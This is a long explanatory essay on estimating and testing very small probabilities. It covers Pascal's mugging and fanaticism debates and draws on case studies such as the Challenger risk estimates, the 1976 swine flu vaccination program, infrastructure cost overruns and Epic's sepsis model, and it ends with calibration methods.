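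However, independence is hard to achieve. If both arguments rely on a theory that has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong in some way that matters, the risk can't fall below about one in 10 million. Giddings and Mangano's arguments about electric charge and about stars both assume that cosmic rays would make the same kind of black hole as the collider, so a mistake about that would undermine both. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and appointing one team to argue that the experiment is dangerous and another to assess the risk neutrally. They think such methods could often make errors several orders of magnitude less likely.

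Yudkowsky's objection to the invented numbers is harder to answer. The added risk is proportional to P(X | not A), and if that were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw would add almost nothing. Ord and colleagues call their collider figures illustrative, and they try to show that their method holds up even if it is probably wrong. If there were a 90% chance that readers should take the report at face value, the probability would be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 10 million, which is still 100 times the reported figure. But this calculation uses their one-in-a-million estimate, which depends on the same guess about P(X | not A).

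Yudkowsky admits that his position is inconsistent. He would be much more alarmed by a lottery machine with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world than by the Large Hadron Collider. Yet he doesn't believe he could make a million statements as secure as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He would rather leave the inconsistency than adjust one of the numbers just to make them agree.

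### Pascal's mugging

If nobody can entirely rule out a catastrophe, the same reasoning might seem to forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects pencils to the end of the world, so disaster seems just as likely if nobody drops the pencil, and the two risks cancel. But for a decision maker who takes every tiny probability seriously, the risks have to cancel almost perfectly. Yudkowsky had already described this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. He imagined a computer program that calculated such probabilities instead of dismissing them. Unless they cancelled exactly, the tiny differences left over would determine everything the program did.

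Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presents the problem as a dialogue between a mugger who has forgotten his gun and the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who maximizes expected utility. The mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet now in exchange for double its value tomorrow, then raises the offer to ten times. Pascal refuses both offers, putting the chance that the mugger would keep his promise at one in 1,000. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's value, Pascal replies that a much larger payment is also much less likely.

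The mugger then claims to have magical powers, and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Pascal values each happy day of life equally, without limit, and values the contents of his wallet at one such day. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, which have an expected value of 100 days. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

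Pascal gives in when he assigns the same probability to every promise, however large. When the promises were of money, he had lowered the probability as the amount grew. If he had kept lowering it at least as fast as the promises grew, none of them could have made the deal attractive. But he would have needed a reason to assign probabilities that way other than wanting to keep his wallet.

At these stakes his threshold probability is about one in 10¹⁸, so he is right to pay if his estimate is accurate and wrong if it is more than 100 times too high. He could never check the estimate against a record, because even if it were accurate, only one in 10 quadrillion similar muggers would be expected to keep his word. Doubting the estimate doesn't obviously help him. The mugger reminds him that "we are all fallible", which is close to Ord and colleagues' point about the collider. Their formula raises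 very low probabilities, and a higher chance of the prize makes the deal look better.

### Errors in orders of magnitude

*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story. Pascal's friend Arnauld warns him that other muggers will come and advises him to decide in advance how to respond, allowing for the mistakes he is likely to make in estimating their honesty.

In one example, Pascal meets two equally common types of mugger, one with a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other with a 10⁻²⁰ chance. He can't tell them apart, but he always judges each mugger to be one type or the other. Whatever he judges, the average chance of honesty is really about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Each mugger offers a prize that makes the deal worth 1.5 times the wallet by Pascal's estimate.

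- If Pascal estimates 10⁻¹⁶, the prize is 1.5 × 10¹⁶ days. Its real expected value is 0.75 days, less than the wallet, so he should plan to refuse.
- If he estimates 10⁻²⁰, the prize is 1.5 × 10²⁰ days. Its real expected value is about 7,500 days, so he should plan to accept.

The friends then consider a more realistic model, in which Pascal has some ability to judge people but makes errors of several orders of magnitude. He is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. Such errors are symmetric in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which for a tiny probability is almost the same as the logarithm of p. But an expected-utility calculation uses the probabilities themselves, so the overestimates outweigh the underestimates. If the true chance is 10⁻¹⁵ and Pascal makes three estimates, one correct, one ten times too high and one ten times too low, they average 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵.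 If his errors in log odds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, his average estimate will be about 14 times the true probability. Unlike the optimizer's curse, this overestimate occurs even when there is only one option.

Russell assumes that Pascal's prior for the true probability is centered on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and that his estimation errors have a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. He reports that Pascal should then divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. This would protect Pascal from a mugger who offers a 100-fold return, but not from one who offers a 1,000-fold return.

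Russell's stated standard deviations don't produce the figure of 225. Although his prior is centered on 10⁻¹⁶, its average is about 4 × 10⁻¹², because a few high probabilities dominate the average. Shrinkage moves estimates toward that average. An estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ falls by a factor of 9, but an estimate of 10⁻¹² is already below the average and rises by a factor of about 2.6. With these standard deviations, Pascal would resist a 100-fold offer only if his estimate was above about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Russell's general conclusion that a planner should cut unusually high estimates and raise unusually low ones still holds.

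A surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, so Pascal should trust it less and raise it. As in the model with two types of mugger, this leads him to a strange plan of turning down muggers who seem especially honest and paying those who seem especially dishonest. Arnauld admits that this plan "does not completely reassure" him. If the errors are wider, Pascal should cut high estimates by more, but the cut is always finite, so a mugger who knows its size can promise enough to offset it.

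When a donor compares charities, nobody raises the offer in this way. Arnauld imagines future donors choosing between nets that protect children from fever and an attempt to build magical machines that would help far more people if it worked. If the donors estimate the benefits and the chance of success, and are as likely to overestimate by a given factor as to underestimate by it, they will tend to overrate the machines. A finite correction may be enough to change their choice, but they would need to know the size of their errors to make it, and Russell chose the figures in his model for illustration.

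### Should tiny probabilities count at all?

These corrections don't help when a tiny probability is accurate. Lottery organizers, for example, know the chance of winning because they know how many tickets there are. Suppose Pascal knew just as reliably that he had one chance in 10 quadrillion of winning 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Paying would still have the higher expected value, even though he would almost certainly lose his wallet.

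Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Otherwise, he says, they can needlessly end up "poor and on death's door". *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, from Tiny Points of Vast Value, lists some of the cut-offs that writers have proposed. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion.

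Under Monton's cut-off, Pascal would keep his wallet, since his estimate of the probability is five times lower than the cut-off. But if that estimate could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, he doesn't know whether the true probability is above or below the cut-off, so ignoring small probabilities also requires good estimates of them. Buffon's cut-off is high enough to make this less of a problem, but under it people should ignore a one-in-a-million chance that a collider would destroy the world.

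The rule also fails when every outcome is improbable. *How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) describes a game that pays K dollars, where K is a randomly chosen whole number between −1 and some large number N. If N is a million, each outcome has a chance of about one in a million, and the average prize is about $500,000. Nobody should turn down this game, yet someone who applied Buffon's cut-off to each outcome would ignore them all. Pruss is sympathetic to ignoring small probabilities and offers an amendment to the rule. Others propose ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a small total probability, so nearly all of this game's outcomes would still count.

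*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) defends the opposite view. Wilkinson asks readers to imagine choosing between giving $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria and giving it to speculative research with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Fanaticism, as he defines it, is the claim that however small the probability of winning, a gamble is better than a modest sure gain if its finite prize is large enough. He grants that this sounds absurd but argues that rejecting it is worse.

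One of Wilkinson's arguments proceeds in small steps. Most people would give up a certainty of saving one life for a 99% chance of saving 1,000, and by the same reasoning would give that up for a 98.01% chance of saving a million. After 3,666 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in 10 quadrillion. Anyone who wants to stop before then has to refuse some step, turning down 1,000 times as many lives to avoid reducing the chance of success by a hundredth of its value. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes let their choices depend on things the choices can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt.

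Wilkinson responds to the intuition that fanaticism must be wrong by citing evidence that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. Jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-100 chance. In another study, many people rated an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. These findings weaken the appeal to intuition, but they also give people a reason to distrust their own estimates of tiny probabilities, which they would need to act as he recommends.

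*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) argues that most real decisions involve small differences in probability rather than small probabilities. A candidate may have roughly an even chance of winning an election, and one more vote changes that chance very slightly. A rule that ignores improbable outcomes doesn't apply here, because neither result is improbable. The voter still has to decide whether a tiny improvement in the odds is worth an hour of her time.

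It is also hard to refuse all such trades consistently. Suppose someone always prefers a small sure gain to a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of a wonderful future. If she starts from certain disaster and faces this choice a million times, she ends up with a million small gains and certain disaster, although the increases together would have made the wonderful future certain. If that future is better than disaster with a million small gains, she must either prefer the worse outcome or have circular preferences.

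The same trade-off appears in arguments about preventing human extinction. Tarsney quotes Bostrom's 2013 estimate that a future interstellar civilization could support at least 10⁵² lives, which Bostrom gave only a 1% chance of being correct. Even at 1%, an action that reduced the risk of extinction by 10⁻³⁰ would be worth 10²⁰ lives in expectation. Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) puts this kind of reasoning into another dialogue, in which a stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger relies on the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect the future of humanity, rather than on any claim to magical powers.

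In his book *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and of its opposite. On this view, two people can agree that an action would reduce the risk of extinction by 10⁻³⁰, an estimate neither could test, and reasonably disagree about whether to take it.

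## How far off have untested estimates been in practice?

Nobody will find out whether an action reduced the risk of extinction by 10⁻³⁰. Less extreme estimates can eventually be compared with what happened, and in a few cases investigators have also worked out who produced the estimate, what could have tested it, and how people used it. Unusually full records of this kind exist for two US government decisions. NASA managers had a precise estimate of the danger of flying the space shuttle that was wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. The health officials who decided in 1976 to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu refused to give a number.

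### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board, after a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets failed. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared the risk estimates people at NASA had been using. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

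The two estimates lead to different decisions. If losing a shuttle and its crew is 1,000 times as bad as a successful flight is good, flying is worthwhile only when the chance of a loss is below about 1 in 1,000. The managers' estimate is 100 times lower than that, and the engineers' is ten times higher.

The engineers didn't all agree, though. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the shuttle's main engines, estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, and an independent consultant estimated 1 or 2 in 100. Feynman based his own figure on the engines' record. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500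 seconds per mission, so that is at least one surprise in every 500 uses of an engine.

The managers' estimate had no such record behind it. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* describes three studies that NASA needed because the shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a space probe carrying plutonium. The first found that solid-fuel boosters had historically failed about 1 time in 40, but NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000, calling this an engineering judgment. The Air Force objected that the study had collected failure data and then disregarded it with "no quantitative justification at all." NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and estimated the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

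NASA could have tested its estimate against the flight record of solid-fuel rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. A shuttle has two boosters, which doubles the risk. NASA replied that the rockets Ullian counted carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman couldn't tell whether NASA meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

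Feynman granted that no practical number of shuttle flights could confirm a risk of 1 in 100,000. But if the real risk was much higher, he argued, ordinary flights would produce damage and near failures, and they had. On several flights, hot gas had eroded O-rings that engineers had designed not to erode at all. Managers took the safe return of those flights as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. They claimed a safety factor of three because the gas had eroded only a third of the depth that would make a ring fail. Feynman answered that a bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load.

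NASA also had a mathematical model of the erosion, which put the maximum at 0.090 inches and later at 0.070. In April 1985 an O-ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, imposed a launch constraint, which is supposed to stop flights until engineers resolve a problem, and then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. When the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned him, he blamed the erosion on a leak check that had failed to detect a badly sealed ring. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the joint between the booster's segments, the kind that failed on Challenger.

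The simplest test concerned the weather. On the night before the launch, the forecast was far colder than for any earlier flight. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far, but their managers overruled them. Managers looked at the flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern, since damage had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. They left out the flights without damage. The commission put them back in:

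| Temperature of the joint at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

The four coldest shuttle flights before Challenger were all among the seven with O-ring damage. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 300. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made this comparison. A statistical model fitted to the earlier launches gives at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the temperature when Challenger was launched, and at least 2% at 60°F. The 13% figure is less certain than it looks because it extends the pattern 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reports that the people who made the final decision didn't know about the recent O-ring problems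 or the engineers' continuing opposition.

### What NASA concluded later

After 30 years of shuttle flights, Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, estimated the risk of earlier flights using NASA's latest risk model, which takes account of the Challenger accident and the 2003 loss of Columbia. She found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and later fell almost tenfold. According to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, her figure for the first flight was 1 in 12. collectSPACE, a space news site, reports slightly higher risks from the study, with 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with Challenger's last.

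To estimate how well NASA could have done without hindsight, Benjamin and colleagues also removed from the model what only the two accidents had revealed. They found that a detailed analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have put the risk about five times too low. If the real risk was 1 in 10, careful analysts would have said about 1 in 50, an error of a factor of 5 instead of 10,000.

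| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| Managers before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers before Challenger | about 1 in 100 |
| Detailed analysis without hindsight, 1986 | about 1 in 50 |
| NASA's later estimate for the first 25 flights | about 1 in 10 |
| Actual record, 135 flights | 1 in 68 |

Sources differ on NASA's official figure. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, Bryan O'Connor, then NASA's director of shuttle operations, gave the estimate before Challenger as 1 in 10,000, which is still about 150 times lower than the actual rate.

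The shuttle flew 135 times, and NASA lost two orbiters. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. The engineers were therefore about right for the program as a whole, but probably too optimistic about its early years. How much too optimistic is uncertain, because Hamlin's figures also come from a model. They imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, and NASA had one. If her figures are right, the chance of at most one loss was about 25%, so the record is consistent with them but doesn't confirm them.

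### The swine flu program

In early 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a flu virus related to the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about half a million Americans. One recruit died, 13 others fell ill, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 had caught the virus. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies against it. Health officials looked for other outbreaks in the rest of New Jersey, at other army camps and abroad, and found none. On March 24, President Gerald Ford announced a program to vaccinate everyone in the United States.

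The Harvard professors Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reconstructed the decision in *The Swine Flu Affair* at the request of the next administration's health secretary. They interviewed the experts who had met on March 10 to advise the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most recalled privately thinking that the chance of an epidemic was between 2% and 20%, though the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. Nobody mentioned a number at the meeting, because these were personal judgments, not scientific findings. The perceived danger grew as the matter moved up through the government.

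| Date in March 1976 | Who | How they described the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most of the CDC's advisers, privately | 2% to 20% |
| 13 | David Sencer, director of the CDC, in a memo | "strong possibility" |
| 15 | James Dickson, a health official, to the health secretary, David Mathews | "Unknown" |
| 15 | Mathews, to the budget director | the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 22 | Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, to Ford | possible, probability unknown |
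| 24 | Ford, to the public | "a very real possibility" |

When Mathews asked directly for the odds, Dickson told him they were unknown. Mathews took this to mean that they were at least above zero, and he thought that was enough. He didn't believe a politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a 2% or 5% chance had seemed too low to spend money on. Ford gathered leading scientists in the White House and asked them to vote by show of hands on whether to go ahead, and all of them voted yes. He asked for objections, heard none, and offered to speak privately with anyone who had doubts. One of the scientists later regretted not saying that the government should wait until it was sure the threat was real.

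In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of *The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg explain that the doctors and scientists didn't state subjective odds because they thought it unprofessional, especially in front of laypeople. Sencer and Cooper were proud of having refused. Without numbers, nobody had to separate the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. Mathews's letter treated both as certain, but a person who gave each a 2% chance would have put a repeat of 1918 at 1 in 2,500.

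Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) polled experts by the Delphi method, in which people give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. They published their results at the end of September, as vaccinations were about to begin, and calculated that an epidemic could cost the country more than $6 billion if the government did nothing. The program's budget was $137 million, so if it could have prevented the whole loss, it would have been worth its budget at any epidemic probability above about 2.3%. If it could have prevented only a third of the loss, the threshold would have been about 7%. Neither threshold counts any harm from the vaccine. Both fall inside the advisers' range of 2% to 20%, so the decision could have depended on which probability in that range was used. At an epidemic probability of 10%, Schoenbaum and colleagues found that offering the vaccine to everyone didn't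 produce the greatest net benefit. A program for adults of 25 and over was economically justifiable if more than 59% of them accepted.

No one could have checked the advisers' odds against a record of similar forecasts. The view that a pandemic was due rested largely on an 11-year cycle that Kilbourne inferred from the dates 1946, 1957 and 1968. But the advisers could have agreed on what new evidence would change their minds. Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, asked at the March 10 meeting when they would switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling the vaccine. According to a reporter who was there, nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected stockpiling because the vaccine took two weeks to work, and air travelers could spread the virus across the country in that time.

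Neustadt and Fineberg think that Sencer should have separated two decisions. Manufacturers had to know at once whether to make the vaccine, because they needed eggs to grow it in. Vaccinating people could have waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. Skeptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that, if the states already had the vaccine, they could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months of the trigger. Instead, the program continued through a summer with no further outbreak. As long as Cooper told Ford that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, Ford had no reason to think that the risk had fallen.

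The program vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. No pandemic came. Doctors began to find cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people, and most leading epidemiologists concluded that there were more cases than chance would explain. The government stopped the program on December 16, and the new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February.

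Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, defended the decision, writing that officials responsible for people's lives should prefer doing too much to doing too little. Had the virus spread, they argued, the benefit of the vaccine would have far exceeded the small apparent risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. They conceded that starting to vaccinate because of the Fort Dix outbreak alone was seriously questionable. Their defense works for making the vaccine, but is weaker for injecting 45 million people before a second outbreak, since the same argument would justify acting on any probability above zero.

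### Larger samples

Both of these cases are famous because they went badly. Collecting all the forecasts of a given kind, including the good ones, is a fairer way to find out how far off estimates usually are.

Benjamin and colleagues count 390 failures in 4,378 rocket launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or about 9%. They compared each type of rocket's early failure rate with the part that engineers could have foreseen. The early rate was about ten times the foreseeable part for the Soviet Soyuz family and about three times for the American Atlas. The two were nearly equal for the Delta, because its designers started from an older rocket, the Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. These ratios depend on how the researchers separated foreseeable failures from surprises, a split they inferred from how failure rates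 fell over time.

Nuclear power gives a more direct comparison, because the prediction came before the accidents. The Reactor Safety Study, a detailed US government analysis from the 1970s, put the chance of an accident that melts a reactor's core at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Benjamin and colleagues count three such accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 5,000, four times the predicted rate. Three accidents are not many to judge from, and if the prediction had been right, the chance of three or more would still have been about 4%. The study also covered only American reactors, and Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design.

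The largest collections of estimates and outcomes concern public works. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the final costs of 258 transport projects in 20 countries with the estimates governments had when they decided to build them. Nearly nine in ten projects cost more than estimated.

| Type of project | Number | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 45% |
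| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 34% |
| Roads | 167 | 20% |
| All | 258 | 28% |

If the forecasters had only lacked good information, their forecasts should have been too low about as often as too high, and should have improved with experience. The researchers found no improvement over 70 years. In 2005 the same three published a study of forecasts of how many people would use 210 such projects. New railways carried on average 51% fewer passengers than forecast. Road traffic was on average 9.5% higher than forecast, but half of the road forecasts were wrong by more than 20% in either direction.

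If benefits are proportional to passengers, a railway with both of the average errors would deliver about half the forecast benefits at 1.45 times the forecast cost, so its real ratio of benefits to costs would be about a third of the forecast one. A railway with forecast benefits of twice its costs would therefore produce benefits worth only about two-thirds of its costs. A government that used those forecasts to compare the expected utility of building the railway with that of doing nothing would wrongly choose to build it, even if its arithmetic were correct.

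Flyvbjerg and his coauthors blamed people who deliberately understated costs to get their projects approved. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau argued in 2013 that some of the error could arise without dishonesty, through the optimizer's curse, because governments tend to build the projects whose forecasts look best. The two explanations have different remedies, but under both, planners can expect the forecasts for approved projects to be too optimistic. The overruns also include the cost of later changes to the plans, so they don't measure forecasting error alone. Planners can still use past overruns to correct a new estimate.

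### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

An estimate can also be in wide use before anyone outside its developer has checked it. Epic, which sells medical record software, supplied hundreds of US hospitals with a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays there. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%.

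Epic had reported that its sepsis model would score a patient with sepsis higher than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. At Michigan the figure was 63%, and guessing would give 50%. At the alert level the hospital used, the model raised alarms in 18% of stays and missed 67% of sepsis cases. About one in eight alarms (12%) was correct, so the alarms are worth having only if a doctor considers a missed case at least seven times as bad as a needless check. Epic responded that the researchers hadn't adjusted the model to their hospital, which it expected customers to do before using it.

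These results come from an old version of the model. In 2022 Epic released a new one, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before relying on it. A 2024 Michigan study of the old version suggested that it had looked better than it was because it picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so even its accurate predictions were not much help to them. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time when they counted just those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection.

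### What one outcome can show

The more extreme an estimate is, the more a single outcome can reveal about it. If the chance of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100 per flight, as engineers estimated, the chance of at least one loss in the first 25 flights was 22%. If it was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, the chance was 1 in 4,000. The Challenger accident was therefore nearly 900 times as probable on the engineers' estimate, and that one accident was enough to discredit the managers' figure. The swine flu outcome is far less informative, because a year without a pandemic had a 98% chance if the probability of one was 2%, and an 80% chance if it was 20%. The advisers' odds may have been excellent, and the only clear error was Mathews's claim that the virus *would* kill a million people.

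People tend to ignore this difference once they know the outcome. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them to rate the probability of each possible result. Those told that the British had won rated a British victory as considerably more probable than those who weren't told, and they were mostly unaware that knowing the result had influenced them.

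Accident investigators face the same problem, because they start from the failure and search backwards for warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose account Jones summarizes, at first believed that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules. She later concluded that they had followed the rules, and that years of flights with eroded O-rings had made the damage seem normal. She thought hindsight had biased the commission's choice of witnesses and documents. Jones adds that the official reports on both shuttle accidents paid too little attention to the underlying risk of about 1 in 100, which meant that a shuttle would have been lost sooner or later even under better managers. Hamlin likewise warns that it is easy to point out risks that became obvious only after 30 years of flying. This objection applies less to the temperature comparison, because the data were available and the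 engineers had raised the question the night before the launch.

Untested estimates can also be too pessimistic. A NASA analysis during the Apollo program put the chance of success at less than 5%, and another estimate was that 30 astronauts would die for every 3 who returned safely. NASA then sent nine crews to the Moon, landed six of them and brought all nine home. Jones reports that the head of NASA thought such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the risk analysis, and that Apollo's success convinced the agency it didn't need such analysis. But a reasonable estimate can look wrong after people act to reduce the danger, and these forecasts may have been partly right when analysts made them. Awareness of the danger, especially after a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967, led engineers to work much harder on safety.

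Most volcanologists regard the evacuation around Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines as a sound decision, though it was drastic and rested on an uncertain estimate. The volcano had been quiet for about 500 years when it began to stir in April 1991, so scientists from the Philippines and the United States had no record of how its eruptions began. They found deposits from enormous past eruptions and gave officials a tree of possible outcomes, with probabilities based partly on judgment. On June 10 the US Air Force evacuated about 15,000 people from Clark Air Base, and Philippine authorities moved tens of thousands of residents from the surrounding area. Five days later Pinatubo produced one of the largest eruptions of the twentieth century. Hundreds of people died, many when roofs collapsed under wet ash, but the two countries' scientific agencies estimated that the evacuations had saved at least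 5,000 lives.

The good outcome doesn't prove that the probabilities were right, just as a false alarm wouldn't have proved them wrong. The case for leaving was strong because staying could have killed thousands. An unnecessary evacuation would have been expensive and made people less willing to leave the next time, but they could have gone home again. The probability needed to justify leaving was therefore low, and the scientists' estimate could have been several times too high without changing the decision.

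## How can a probability estimate be tested before anyone acts on it?

Most decisions leave more room for checking than the one at Pinatubo, where scientists had about two months and no record to check their estimate against. The most convincing check is to score the source's earlier forecasts of the same kind of event. If there are none, people can test a model on data from a new place or period, quiz the experts on questions with known answers, or compare the estimate with how often similar events have happened.

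### Scoring past forecasts

A record is useful only if the source wrote its forecasts down before anyone knew the outcomes, with a clear rule for what would count as the event happening. The usual way to display one is a calibration table, which groups the forecasts by stated probability and sets the number of events expected beside the number that happened. For the overconfident forecaster it looks like this:

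| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events expected | Events that happened | Likely range if she were calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 35 | 41 to 49 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 15 | 1 to 9 |

Both counts are well outside the range that luck would explain. With a shorter record, luck might have explained them. If she had said 90% only ten times and seven of the events had happened, the frequency would still be 70%, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see seven or fewer of the ten events happen 7% of the time.

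Large tables can also mislead, because errors in different subjects may cancel out. *The knowability of the future* examines about one million resolved contracts from four prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Across twelve subject areas, events happened about as often as the prices implied. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that closer analysis found consistent overestimates or underestimates in some highly consequential areas. Anyone relying on a market price in one of those areas needs a table for that area alone, which will contain far fewer contracts.

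A track record also depends on who chose the questions. A consultant who shows a client only his twenty best forecasts gives no evidence about the others, and anyone can build a good record by predicting outcomes that are already nearly certain.

### How many cases a test needs

If a type of event happens 70% of the time, its observed frequency in a group of 50 will usually fall within 13 percentage points of that. In a group of 200 the margin is about 6 points, and in a group of 1,000 about 3. So a few dozen forecasts can reveal an error of 20 points, but finding an error of 5 points takes hundreds.

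Rare events are harder, because a record may contain no failures at all. Suppose each trial has a probability r of failing, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that such a record leaves plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch, so its record was consistent with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight. The table shows that those flights could do little to settle the disagreement between NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100, and its managers, who put it at 1 in 100,000.

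| Flights without a loss | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance of such a record at 1 in 100 | Chance of such a record at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 12% | 79% | 99.98% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% | 99.7% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | practically 0 | 5% |

Before the Challenger accident, NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights before the accident were likely under either estimate, so they did little to show which was right. To support the managers' figure with 95% confidence, NASA would have had to launch a shuttle every day for more than 800 years without an accident.

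The 3/n rule also assumes that the next trial will be like the earlier ones. None of the 24 earlier flights had launched in cold close to that of Challenger's last launch, so the 12% bound didn't apply to it. Smaller failures are often a better test than disasters because there are more of them. Seven of the 24 flights came back with O-ring damage, which is enough to reject the idea that engineers understood the joint.

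Counting trials can exaggerate the evidence when the trials aren't independent. Fifty forecasts about one national election may all fail together if the polls were wrong everywhere, so they amount to far fewer than fifty tests.

### Trying a model on a new place or time

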